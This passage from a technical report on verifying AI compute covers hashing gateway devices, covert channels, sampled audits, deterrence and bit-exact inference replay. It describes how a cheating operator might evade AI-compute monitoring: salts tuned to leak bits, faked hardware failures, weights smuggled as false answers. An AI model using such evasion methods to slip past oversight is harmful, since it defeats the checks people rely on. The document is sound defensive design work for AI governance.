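A cheating prover, however, could deliberately use its own computers to search for two records with the same hash, then send the harmless-looking one or the other as needed. For an ordinary 128-bit hash, this takes about $2.3\times10^{19}$ attempts. A specialised Bitcoin-mining chip, which computes about 200 trillion hashes per second, sets a rate at which the search would take 32 hours. For a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256, the search would take tens of quadrillions of years at the same rate. Binding is therefore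 the easy property to secure, provided the designers choose a long cryptographic hash.

### How each side checks the other's chips

The processor that computes the hashes belongs to the verifier but sits inside the prover's facility. It handles customers' requests in readable form, so the prover has good reason to worry about what the processor sends out.

The prover's main protection against leaks is that hashing is deterministic. The prover has its own copy of the traffic and knows the hash function, so it can recompute every hash and compare it with the one sent over the fibre. If the hash processor put a line of someone's conversation into its output, the two values would not match.

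A correct hash could still carry a hidden signal in its timing or in the exact colour and brightness of the light. So before leaving, the hashes pass through a re-timing stage that belongs to the prover. This stage turns the light into an electrical signal, holds it, and sends fresh light on its own schedule. The hash processor does not attach timestamps, because their last digits could also hide a signal and nobody could check them. Instead, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that both parties record when they receive each hash.

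The prover's re-timing stage could alter the hashes, so another splitter after that stage sends a copy of them back to the hash processor, which compares the copy with what it sent. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the prover from interfering with the verifier's branch of the fibre.

The re-timing stage would have to hold each hash until the prover had recomputed it and compared the two. A 256-bit hash is as long as a common type of encryption key, so a malicious processor could send the key that protects the model weights in place of a hash. If the prover made its comparison later, it would catch the substitution only after the key had leaked. Even with the hold, a processor could fail on purpose and reveal about one bit per failure. *A system overview* suggests that the parties agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

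### Guessing the traffic behind a hash

Hiding is harder to achieve because the verifier can run a *dictionary attack*, in which it hashes many plausible records and compares the results with the hashes it holds.

If the device hashed each frame of a streamed answer separately, the verifier could read every answer, provided each frame carried one token and the rest of the frame was predictable. The verifier could hash one frame for each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary, store the results in a table, and look up each recorded hash.

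Cankaya and colleagues estimate how many tokens a hash has to cover before this fails. They give the attacker one chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second for a month:

$$2\times10^{14}\times 2.6\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 5.2\times10^{20}\ \text{guesses}.$$

There are $(2\times10^5)^n$ sequences of $n$ tokens, so the attacker can try them all up to a length of

$$n=\log_{200{,}000}\left(5.2\times10^{20}\right)\approx 3.9.$$

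With 1,000 such chips, the figure rises only to 4.5. Real text is more predictable than random tokens, however. If only 1,000 tokens are likely at each position, the same month of work covers

$$n=\log_{1{,}000}\left(5.2\times10^{20}\right)\approx 6.9.$$

Their remedy is to put at least 10 tokens in each message, or to hash about 100 frames together. Customers would hardly notice if text arrived ten tokens at a time.

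The assumption about the chip favours the attacker, since Bitcoin chips hash short inputs of one fixed kind and a chip for longer records would probably be 10 to 100 times slower. The assumption of 1,000 likely tokens seems less cautious, because a good language model often narrows the next token to far fewer. With ten likely tokens per position, the same number of guesses would cover about 20 tokens, and the ten-token remedy would fail. Groups of 100 frames would still be safe for ordinary conversation.

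Hashing doesn't hide a record, however long, if the verifier can guess its entire contents. For example, the verifier can test whether the data centre has downloaded a particular public dataset by fetching the dataset, splitting it into records as the device would, and looking for their hashes. Identical records also have identical hashes, so the verifier can tell when the same content crosses the cable twice.

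In practice, answers often come with an identifier and a creation time that the verifier cannot easily guess, which would prevent most dictionary attacks. But the prover might drop these fields to save storage, and fields with unpredictable contents are also a convenient place to hide messages.

Cryptographers usually solve the problem with a *salt*, a random value $r$ that they hash together with the record:

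$$c=H(r\,\|\,x),$$

where $\|$ means "followed by". Without a long random $r$, even a correct guess at $x$ is useless. The difficulty is who should choose it. A verifier that knew the salt could simply include it in its guesses. A prover that could pick the salt after seeing the traffic might try about 1,000 values until the first ten bits of the hash spelled part of a message. Since the prover receives a copy of every hash, its staff outside the facility could read the message there. A large cluster might produce a million hashes per second, so the trick could carry 10 megabits per second.

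The coin flip can also solve this. If the two generators inside the facility fix the salt before the traffic arrives, the prover cannot tailor it to the traffic. The verifier's headquarters might know its own generator's half, but it never learns the prover's half as long as the result stays inside. The prover would store the salts and produce them when it opens a record. To save space, the parties could derive an hour's salts from one random seed.

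### Group size and the manifest

The size of the group affects how much work an audit takes, as well as how well secrets are protected. If the device hashed every frame separately, opening one hash would mean replaying a single token, but there would be an enormous number of hashes to store. If it hashed a month of traffic together, there would be only one hash, but checking it would mean replaying the whole month. *A system overview* lists the right size as an open question and says the parties would have to agree on a fixed rule.

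Whatever the rule, some responses will span more than one group. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 frames and each frame carries one token. One customer's prompt produces a response of 120 tokens, and the next customer's produces one of 70. The first hash, $h_1$, covers the whole first response and the first 30 tokens of the second. The second hash, $h_2$, covers the other 40 tokens and has room for another 110 frames.

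| Hash | Frames in the group | What the manifest lists |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1–120 | Prompt 1, response 1, tokens 1–120 |
| $h_1$ | 121–150 | Prompt 2, response 2, tokens 1–30 |
| $h_2$ | 1–40 | Prompt 2, response 2, tokens 31–70 |
| $h_2$ | 41–150 | The responses that follow |

If the verifier picks $h_1$, the prover looks up the entry and loads both prompts and both responses into the auditing environment. The computers there replay the responses, assemble the same 150 frames in the same order, and hash them. The token positions in the manifest specify where to cut the second response. Without them, the hash would not match even if the prover had been honest.

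Unlike in this example, a pod in real traffic answers many customers at once. The 256-accelerator pod from the bandwidth estimate above produces 385,000 tokens per second. If each customer receives 50 tokens per second, the pod is writing 7,700 answers at the same time, and 150 consecutive frames could belong to 150 different answers. The manifest would then need 150 entries for one hash, and a replay would have to load 150 conversations to check one token in each. Grouping the frames by connection would avoid this, but it would make the hash processor more complicated and show the verifier roughly how long each answer was.

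The prover must also be able to reproduce every byte that the device hashed. A replay reproduces the tokens but not the identifier and creation time sent with each one, so the prover has to store those or rebuild them. The operating system may also split the same answer into different packets on different runs. The prover can either store the whole stream as it was sent or use network software that always splits data the same way. *A system overview* reports that researchers had demonstrated such software across several machines but had not yet published the work. Amodo Design thinks the most important open question is how to define consistently what to hash.

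*A system overview* describes a private and a public version of the manifest. The private version contains the tokens and other details that the auditing environment needs. The public version, which is optional, gives the verifier only broad labels, so that it can choose what kind of record to open. For example, the labels might show that one range of hashes belongs to an answer and the next to a file download. The verifier does not have to trust the labels, because the auditing environment checks them against the traffic.

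It would be sensible for the prover to hash the private manifest too and hand over that hash before the verifier chooses any records. Otherwise the prover could wait to see which records are chosen and then make up an explanation to fit them.

### Detecting missing and reordered hashes

Each hash protects one record but does not show whether the list of hashes is complete. The hashes pass through the prover's re-timing stage and site on their way to the verifier, so a prover who wanted to hide an hour of traffic might try to delete or replace that hour's hashes.

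One defence is a *hash chain*. The device combines each new hash $h_i$ with the result of the previous step:

$$C_i=H(C_{i-1}\,\|\,h_i).$$

If someone removes $h_7$ or swaps it with $h_8$, every later value in the chain changes. The verifier can recompute the chain from the hashes it received and compare the result with the device's latest value.

A *Merkle tree* does a similar job but makes it easier to check a single record. The device hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the *root*, is left. For four commitments, the root is

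$$R=H\big(H(h_1\|h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3\|h_4)\big).$$

To show that $h_3$ belongs to the tree, the prover supplies $h_4$ and $H(h_1\|h_2)$. The verifier can then recompute $R$ without seeing the rest. For a tree over a million commitments, a proof needs only 20 such values, or 640 bytes. *A system overview* suggests a variant called a Merkle mountain range, made of several complete trees side by side, so that the device can add commitments without rebuilding old trees.

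The device would sign each root with a secret key, so that the prover could not replace the root along with the hashes. The signature would also stop the verifier from inventing a hash that the device never produced. However, neither a chain nor a tree reveals that someone has cut off its end. To make this detectable, the device could send a numbered, signed root at fixed times, such as every second, even when there is no traffic. A missing root would then alert the verifier.

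Signatures bring back a small version of the trust problem, because the prover can recompute a hash but cannot compute a signature without the key. Many signature schemes have the signer choose a random value, and a malicious device could encode information in that choice. Simmons's prisoners communicated similarly, through the codes that authenticated their letters. The parties could avoid this by using a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, and the prover can check that signature with the public key.

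A hash tree can also greatly reduce how much data the verifier has to store. A reader who commented on Amodo Design's post pointed out that the prover has to keep the original data anyway and can rebuild the individual hashes from it, so the verifier needs to keep only the roots. At one 32-byte root per second, that comes to about one gigabyte per year.

### What storage would cost

Cankaya and colleagues work out the storage for a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. Together these produce 200 million tokens per second, or $6.3\times10^{15}$ per year. The estimate assumes that every token travels in its own frame, in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, and that the device hashes each frame separately. The verifier would have to store

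$$6.3\times10^{15}\times 32\ \text{bytes}\approx 200\ \text{petabytes of hashes per year},$$

and the prover

$$6.3\times10^{15}\times 200\ \text{bytes}\approx 1{,}260\ \text{petabytes of traffic per year}.$$

A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes. The prover would need 45,000 hard disks of 28 terabytes each. At the early 2026 price of about €500 per disk, they would cost about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

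Cankaya and colleagues call this an upper bound because the assumptions are deliberately wasteful. A standard Ethernet frame holds up to 1,500 bytes, enough for seven of these wrappers, and a wrapper can hold several tokens. The prover could compress the traffic, or store only the tokens and rebuild the wrappers when it needs them. At four bytes per token, the year's answers would fill 25 petabytes, or about 900 disks. Hashing the frames in groups of 150 would shrink the hashes from 200 petabytes to 1.3.

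This figure is an upper bound only for streamed text, though. It covers a single copy on bare disks, without servers, electricity, backups or replacements for disks that fail. It also leaves out customers' prompts, which should add no more than about a tenth, and, more importantly, all other frontend traffic. With Cankaya's hundredfold allowance for that traffic, the disks would cost €2.25 billion, a large part of the cost of the data centre. The real figure should be much lower, because a prover that downloads the same file a thousand times can store just one copy.

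### What has been built

No one has built a complete Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a software simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits per second. A single 256-accelerator pod serving text needs about 20 times that rate, and the output of their 100,000-accelerator example needs about 8,000 times that rate. Python is slow, so these ratios are weak evidence about the design, but it has not been tested at full speed.

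The main evidence for feasibility comes from existing components. Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, an active warden that runs on a reprogrammed network switch. It tracked 200,000 connections at once, and wardens of this kind have handled links of 100 gigabits per second. Google's Espresso system processes internet traffic in software at 37 gigabits per second on one ordinary server. However, NetWarden did not have to satisfy two owners who distrust each other.

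Amodo Design has tested how fast ordinary equipment can hash traffic from a 400-gigabit link. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when the frames were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not at 512 bytes or below. An Nvidia network card with a built-in processor did worse. Its dedicated encryption circuits levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second because the data had to pass through the card's memory twice. Amodo Design concludes that a server on every link would probably be unacceptable where thousands of links need monitoring, and that such schemes will likely need FPGAs or custom chips.

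AES-GMAC and SipHash did best in these tests, but they fit the Secure Gateway Device badly because both use a secret key. Amodo Design sees the key as a possible advantage, since only the verifier's hardware could then produce a valid fingerprint. But a prover without the key could not recompute the fingerprints to check that they contained nothing else. If the prover had the key, the fingerprints would no longer be binding, because anyone who knows an AES-GMAC key can easily construct two records with the same fingerprint.

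BLAKE3, the only function tested that works without a key, kept up with the link only when the frames were 9,000 bytes long. Hashing frames in groups should help, because BLAKE3 is fast on large inputs. When Amodo Design tested it on data already in memory, it exceeded 400 gigabits per second on inputs larger than about four kilobytes. A group of 150 frames of 200 bytes each would be 30 kilobytes. But the server would still have to receive each small frame separately, which caused much of the slowdown in the tests.

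FPGAs look more promising. Cankaya and colleagues cite a published circuit that computes SHA-3, another hash function that needs no key, at 34 gigabits per second. Twelve copies would take up 13 per cent of a chip that costs around $4,000 and handle about 410 gigabits per second, more than the roughly 320 gigabits per second that 100,000 accelerators stream out. FPGAs also make sabotage at the factory harder, because whoever tampers with the chip does not know which circuit the buyer will later load onto it. Amodo Design left building an FPGA prototype to future work, and according to *A system overview*, nobody has yet built an active warden directly into an FPGA's circuits.

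No one has tested the arrangement of mutual checks against an attacker either. *A system overview* asks, for instance, how the device should raise an alarm when the two sides' processors disagree, since a hostile state might try to block or forge it. Cankaya and colleagues think that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time. The demonstration would need one server to run a model, an FPGA-based gateway, and another server to replay the opened records.

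## Choosing which records to open

Once the verifier holds hashes of the prover's records, the audit opens a random sample of those records, because replaying all of them could take as much computing as the facility's original work. Opening a few thousand records can show that false ones are uncommon, however large the facility is, but it will almost certainly miss a handful of false records among billions.

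### The detection formula

A record is false if the manifest misdescribes it, for instance by naming the approved model when another model wrote the answer. Suppose a share $p$ of all records is false. One random draw then produces a true record with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws produce only true records with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one false record is what remains:

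$$P_{\text{detect}}=1-(1-p)^n.$$

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives these values:

| Records opened | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | Share ruled out by a clean result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | above 0.30% |
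| 3,000 | about 100% | 95.0% | above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 99.995% | above 0.03% |

The last column comes from solving the formula for $p$, the share of false records, at 95 per cent confidence. For example, if more than 0.1 per cent of the records were false, fewer than one in twenty audits of 3,000 records would find no false ones. For other shares, 95 per cent confidence takes about $3/p$ openings, because $(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$ and $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$.

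The total number of records does not appear in the formula because each draw has the same chance of hitting a false record whether the facility made a million records or a trillion, as long as the same share is false. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks for customers of fine-tuning and inference services, gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation are false. A customer who checks ten blocks has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one false block. Ten checks would work equally well on a billion blocks if a tenth were false. In a small collection the chance is very slightly higher if the verifier never opens the same record twice, because each true record it opens leaves a larger share of false ones among the rest.

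Routine audits therefore require little compute. The reference facility in *A system overview* has 200,000 accelerators and answers about 17 billion requests per day, or 85,000 per accelerator. Replaying 3,000 requests would take one accelerator less than an hour if replay were as efficient as the original service.

### Conditions for the formula

The prover must commit to both the records and the manifest before it learns which records the verifier will open. A prover that knew Tuesday's sample on Monday could run the approved model for exactly those requests and do as it liked with the rest. A predictable rule, such as opening every millionth record, would also reveal the sample. Habits can help the prover too. If the verifier never went back more than a month, the prover could stop worrying about a false record after 31 days. *A system overview* proposes that the verifier be able to recheck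 old records with newer software, so that a cheating prover also has to fool tests that don't exist yet. This requires the prover to store everything for longer.

The verifier must also be able to draw every record. It cannot draw traffic that bypassed the tap, because that traffic has no hash. It also cannot draw traffic whose hash was lost on the way to the verifier, though numbered, signed roots would expose the gap. Exemptions are just as dangerous. If the parties agree to exempt a category of records, perhaps because it is secret or takes a lot of compute to replay, a sensible cheat will put its false records there.

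Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, plans inspections of 7,852 Starlink satellites to check that none hides a nuclear warhead. If all of them are inspected, 67 satellites in awkward orbits, less than 1 per cent of the total, take up 16 per cent of the inspection craft. He recommends checking those satellites in some other way, for example on the ground. Auditors could likewise use a less demanding test for the records that take the most resources to check, but they should not skip them.

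Finally, the formula assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it opens. If the check recognises one only with probability $d$, each draw exposes a false record with probability $pd$, and

$$P_{\text{detect}}=1-(1-pd)^n.$$

A check that works half the time therefore needs about twice as many openings. The value of $d$ depends partly on how much of a computation the verifier examines. *A system overview* points out that sampling is more efficient when each record covers a small piece of work, such as the calculation behind one token. But one token is weak evidence about which model ran, since two good models will often pick the same next word. The prover would have to record some intermediate numbers as well to make these small pieces useful.

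The extended formula assumes that failures to recognise false records are independent. That is reasonable for random noise but not for a clever opponent. If the prover finds a trick that the check never detects, $d$ is zero for that trick, and opening more records does not help. *A system overview* notes that an attacker could rehearse in secret on a copy of the verification equipment until it found a trick that worked reliably. The relevant value of $d$ is therefore the one for the best trick the prover can find. Nobody can measure that value directly, and tests by hired attackers give only an upper limit on it.

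### Rare violations

The formula works in shares, but some violations come in fixed numbers. If 1,000 of the reference facility's 17 billion daily records are false, then

$$p=\frac{1{,}000}{1.7\times10^{10}}\approx 5.9\times10^{-8},\qquad 1-(1-p)^{3{,}000}\approx 0.00018.$$

The audit has about a 0.02 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 records. To raise this to 95 per cent, the verifier would have to open about 51 million records per day, or 0.3 per cent of the total. *A system overview* expects software to screen millions of workloads per day, but opening three million records would give only about a 16 per cent chance.

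The sample can stay the same size in a larger facility only if the verifier cares about the share of false records rather than their number. In a facility ten times as large, finding the same 1,000 false records takes ten times as many openings. A small share can also amount to a lot of work, since a clean audit of 3,000 records could still miss almost 17 million false answers per day.

How much this matters depends on what the prover wants to do. To smuggle out a secretly trained trillion-weight model disguised as ordinary thousand-token answers, the prover would need to send 500 million false answers. That is about 3 per cent of a day's traffic, so if they were all sent in one day, 100 openings would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Spreading the answers over a year would not help, because a verifier making 3,000 openings per day could expect to draw nearly 90 of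 them over that year.

Other violations need few records. *A system overview* considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or help with weapons, the hardest violation to catch. The manifest could describe those records truthfully, so the audit would have to identify what the text was for, but the sampling problem is the same, since a thousand answers might be enough to plan one operation. Training can also leave few records, because a job can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks while sending only a few files over the frontend.

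### Weighting the sample

For the training job, the verifier can solve this by drawing according to computing time. It picks a random accelerator and a random hour, and the prover opens a record of whatever the manifest lists there. Suppose a falsely declared job uses 10,000 of the 200,000 accelerators for a day and produces 500 records. If every record is equally likely to be drawn, 3,000 openings have about a 0.009 per cent chance of finding the job. If every accelerator-hour is equally likely instead, each draw has a 5 per cent chance of landing on the job, and 60 draws have about a 95 per cent chance of finding it. However, the prover supplies the times in the manifest, so this works only if the verifier also checks that they add up to what the hardware could have done.

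Sampling each declared type of record separately, known as stratified sampling, can help as much. Suppose 100,000 of the day's records are file transfers and the 1,000 false records are among them. Since 1 per cent of the file transfers are then false, opening 300 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. But the prover writes the labels, and it would rather label the false records as customer answers, where they would be one in 17 million.

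Labels are therefore useful to the extent that the verifier can catch wrong ones with little computing. Telling a file transfer from a chat answer takes far less computing than replaying either, so the auditing environment could check the labels on a large sample and replay a small part of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* also recommends that customers adapt their sampling to the threats they care about most. The verifier still needs to open some records of every type at random, or the prover will know which type is never checked.

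Repeating the audit helps against a prover that keeps cheating. If a single audit catches it with probability $q$, then $m$ independent audits of fresh violations catch it with probability

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

If 1,000 records are false every day and the verifier opens 3,000 a day, the chance of finding at least one false record over a year is about 6 per cent, which is low but over 300 times the chance on a single day. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore argues that the chance of detection in one round understates how much spot checks deter cheating. The risk does not accumulate for a prover that needs its 1,000 answers only once, unless the verifier keeps drawing from that day's records.

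A verifier can also open a whole interval, meaning every record from a stretch of time. *A system overview* says that a verifier without labels would have to open intervals long enough to contain complete files, since a single hash may cover only part of a file. Opening an interval shows whether anything unexplained passed between the declared answers, and it may reveal a pattern that no single record would. It therefore raises $d$ in the formula.

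Intervals are a poor way to search, though. One pod of 256 accelerators in the reference facility answers about 250 requests per second, so 12 seconds of its traffic contain about 3,000 requests. If one of the facility's roughly 780 pods gives only false answers for one hour each day, opening 3,000 scattered records has about a 15 per cent chance of catching it. Opening one random 12-second interval from one random pod takes the same amount of replay but has only about a 0.005 per cent chance. An audit should probably spend most of its effort on scattered records and open an occasional interval.

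### The covert adversary

A low chance of detection may still deter a prover that has a lot to lose. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, gave cryptographers a way to reason about this. Until then, protocol designers had mostly assumed either a semi-honest opponent, which follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from the messages it sees, or a malicious one, which may do anything. Protocols that protected against malicious opponents were often too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell proposed an opponent in between, the covert adversary, which is willing to break any rule but does not want to be caught. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy.

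Their definition gives each protocol a *deterrence factor* $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If a strategy would let a party cheat successfully with probability $s$, the honest parties must catch that party with probability at least $\varepsilon s$. They tied detection to the amount of cheating because a party that behaves honestly 99 per cent of the time can be caught in only 1 per cent of cases.

Accepting a deterrence factor $\varepsilon<1$ saves a lot of work. In one protocol, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other party opens all but one to check them. With ten copies and similar settings for the rest of the protocol, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.9. A data centre audit opens very few of the records, so its deterrence factor against a small violation is far lower.

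*A system overview* turns the idea into a condition. If $q$ is the chance of detection, $C$ the cost of being caught and $G$ the expected gain, the prover has no reason to cheat when

$$q\,C>G.$$

If $q$ is 37 per cent, the cost must be at least 2.7 times the gain. If $q$ is 6 per cent, the cost must be 16 times the gain, and at 0.02 per cent it must be more than 5,000 times.

The 37 per cent figure comes from Huber's satellite inspection example. Inspectors visit a random tenth of the constellation and recognise a warhead 90 per cent of the time, so each warhead escapes detection with probability $1-0.1\times0.9=0.91$. If there are five warheads, all of them escape with probability $0.91^5\approx0.62$. Finding no warheads would therefore be weak evidence of compliance, giving only 43 per cent assurance that no more than five were in orbit. Yet Huber thinks the risk of discovery may be quite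 enough to deter a state from deploying five, and says that the IAEA's nuclear inspections rest on similar reasoning. This is a judgement about how states would behave, since he does not estimate what they would gain or lose.

### When deterrence fails

No sampling rate can deter a prover that values one success above any penalty. The chance of detection cannot exceed 1, so the condition fails whenever $G$ is greater than $C$. For example, a government might believe that a secret training run would give it a lasting military lead. The usual penalty for breaking an arms agreement is that the other side stops complying too, and a state that expects to be far ahead by then may not be deterred by that.

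Late detection has a similar effect. Aumann and Lindell distinguish protocols in which a caught cheater learns nothing from weaker ones in which it keeps what it learned, which they compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. An audit that opens records weeks later is of the weaker kind, because by then the prover has used the forbidden answers or copied the model. Frequent audits limit how long the prover can benefit before it is caught.

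The expected penalty for cheating also depends on whether others believe the accusation. A mismatch might come from cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software. If other governments accept the finding as proof only half the time, the expected penalty halves. Aumann and Lindell require that their protocols almost never accuse an honest party, partly because a cheat could otherwise blame a glitch. An AI audit would likewise need a low rate of false alarms and an agreed way to investigate mismatches.

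The prover also chooses how many records to falsify. Once it has falsified so many that detection is nearly certain, falsifying more increases its gain but barely increases its risk. A fixed penalty therefore gives a prover that has decided to cheat a reason to cheat on a large scale. Penalties that grow with the size of the violation would remove that incentive, but the auditors would then have to estimate that size as well as find a false record.

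And the prover may not be a single decision-maker. *A system overview* assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cooperate. If a company cheats without its government's knowledge, the company gains while the country bears many of the consequences. Domestic penalties would have to correct that imbalance.

### Who chooses

The simplest arrangement is to let the verifier choose alone. The verifier can then keep its choice secret until the last moment and follow up any suspicion without explaining it. However, the prover cannot tell whether the sample is random or whether the verifier is picking the records it most wants to attack.

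In a shared random draw, the prover would first commit to its records. The parties would then use the coin-flip protocol to choose the sample, so neither side could control which records were opened. This suits routine audits, which only need a random sample. It is useless for following up a tip, because a random draw has almost no chance of selecting the suspicious minute.

A *quota* would let the verifier itself choose a limited number of records to open. Arms control has precedents for fixed inspection rules, and Huber lists an annual quota and criteria for selecting targets as the first things a treaty on inspecting satellites would need. The inspectors he describes would also have to announce their targets, often days in advance, so the treaty would oblige a satellite's operator to keep it in the same orbit until the inspection. Advance notice does less harm in an audit of hashed records,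 because the prover can no longer change the records and can only claim to have lost them.

It is less clear what should trigger a targeted request. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses software that estimates from power use and communication between chips whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers. It leaves open how much access inspectors should get when the software reports a likely violation, and how often they may follow up. It also lists the risk of leaking sensitive data as an uncertainty.

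The prover would resist targeted requests because they could expose confidential information. The risk is small if the verifier can only check whether a record matches its manifest entry. For an honest prover the result is always "match", so the verifier learns almost nothing, however it chooses records. The risk grows if the auditing environment also answers questions about the records' content, because twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility in a million. A verifier that could choose both the record and the question might, for instance, ask about requests a defence ministry sent during a crisis.

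Targeting would also help a verifier exploit a flaw in the auditing environment. *A system overview* warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there, because some of the computers belong to the verifier and handle weights and customer data. If records were selected at random, a leak would most likely expose part of an arbitrary customer's conversation, but a verifier that could choose records could first have the prover load the most valuable one in the data centre.

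The verifier also has secrets to protect. If it requests the traffic of one pod at 14:03 on a particular day, the prover can infer that the verifier has a source, and perhaps who it is. Hiding a few targeted requests among thousands of random ones would protect the source, but then the prover could not check that the verifier was staying within its quota. The parties would have to decide whether the verifier risks exposing its sources or the prover risks requests beyond the quota.

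A workable compromise might be to choose nearly all the records to open by a shared draw and the rest under a small quota. The quota could allow only the fixed "match" test and exclude any question that the parties had not approved beforehand. A prover with little to hide from the verifier, such as a company reporting to its own government, could accept looser limits.

### Records reported as lost

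The verifier will eventually draw a record that the prover says it no longer has. *A system overview* treats a missing record as a failed challenge, just like one that does not match its hash. If the verifier drew a replacement instead, the prover could claim to have lost every false record that was drawn, and the chance of detection would fall to zero.

Aumann and Lindell considered an older form of the same excuse, in which a party stops halfway through a protocol and says that its computer crashed. They were willing to count this as cheating, because an honest party can save its work to disk before each step and carry on after a restart. A crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical moment would be very suspicious.

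Disks fail, so the rule is fair only if the prover keeps enough copies. Suppose, for illustration, that a disk has a 1 per cent chance of failing before anyone copies its contents. With one copy of each record, about 30 of every 3,000 openings would find nothing, and a cheat could easily hide among them. With copies on three disks that fail independently, one record in a million would be lost, so at 3,000 openings per day, an opening would find nothing about once a year. The prover could often rebuild a lost answer. If it still has the prompt, the model and the settings, a bit-exact replay will produce the same text, and the hash will show that the text is right.

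The parties might still agree on a small allowance for losses, but the prover can use all of it to cheat. An allowance of 0.1 per cent would cover 17 million missing answers per day in the reference facility. Abuse would be harder if the prover had to report losses as soon as it discovered them, because a loss reported only after the draw would then look more suspicious. The prover could also commit in advance to which disk holds which records, so that the verifier could open other records from the same disk as a missing one. A broken disk would destroy those records too, so finding them intact would suggest that the loss was faked.

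Some records break off partway because the hardware failed while the model was writing. A replay can confirm the part that was sent, but not that the failure was real. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a prover could fake such failures and encode a message in the point where each answer stops. In an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, that point can carry about 13 bits. They estimate 96 hardware failures per day among 200,000 accelerators, based on the failure rate Meta reported while training a model. A prover that stayed within that rate could send only about one kilobit per day. They suggest searching the hashed traffic for failure rates that look too high. The failure estimate is rough because it comes from training, and they found no comparable data for inference. The parties would therefore have to measure a normal rate before they could call any rate suspicious.

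## Replaying declared inference

To replay a customer's request, the auditing environment needs more from the manifest than the name of the model. The entry has to give:

- the exact model weights, in the number format the service used
- the complete input, including any instructions the provider added to the customer's text
- the sampling seed, which is the number from which the software derives its random choices, and the sampling settings
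- the type of accelerator
- the versions of the software, including any custom code
- how the prover split the model across accelerators
- the batch size at each step, meaning how many requests the chips processed together.

Most of this list comes from *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), which leaves out the sampling seed and settings because it concentrates on the arithmetic before sampling. The hardware, software and weights may stay the same for weeks, so the prover can declare them once. The batch size changes constantly, but logging it takes only one whole number per step. If the chips read new prompts and write answers in the same step, the manifest also needs the length of each request and whether the chips were reading its prompt or writing its answer.

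### Why one request can produce different answers

Accelerators keep a fixed number of digits and round the result when they add. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and rounds to the nearest value. Adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because the chip rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101:

$$(100+0.4)+0.4\to 100,\qquad 100+(0.4+0.4)\to 101.$$

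Real chips keep more digits, in binary, but a language model adds up thousands of products to get a single intermediate number. The differences carry through dozens of layers. They usually do not affect the text, but when two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The model then continues a different text, and the two answers may have little in common.

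In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that when the same request gives different results, the usual cause is a change in batch size. With 200 requests in a batch, each core can do the whole sum for one request. With four requests, most cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes how they round. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers often blamed the unpredictable order in which the chip's many cores finish, but the paper showed that this is mostly wrong. A graphics processor that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times returns the same bits every time.

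A lab cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gave the large model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times. The model always chose the likeliest token, yet it produced 80 different texts.

The type of chip matters too, because each generation of Nvidia chips has its own way of adding built into the silicon. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a sum of four products whose true value is 0.002:

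$$65504\times1+1\times0.001-65504\times1+1\times0.001.$$

An A100 returns 0.0020, while an L40S returns 0. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service built for reproducible answers, reports identical outputs in every test on the same type of chip, even on different machines. The outputs never matched in tests that compared an A100 with an H100. The service's developers traced some unexplained differences to faulty memory and fixed them by switching on error correction.

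A few programs add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, so nobody can reliably reproduce their results. Cankaya found one in the software for certain compressed models. Repeated runs of one compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave different results with this program but identical results with an alternative. He found no other source of true randomness in the arithmetic. An agreement could forbid such programs for inference.

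### Accepting small differences

One way to deal with rounding is to tolerate it. Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each recorded token is from the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen with the same random numbers.

Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on how a common inference program, vLLM, samples. The model gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $\ell_i$. The software adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines all the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can generate the same noise and add it to its own scores $\hat\ell_i$. For a recorded token $t$, the method computes

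$$\delta=\max_i\left(\hat\ell_i+T g_i\right)-\left(\hat\ell_t+T g_t\right).$$

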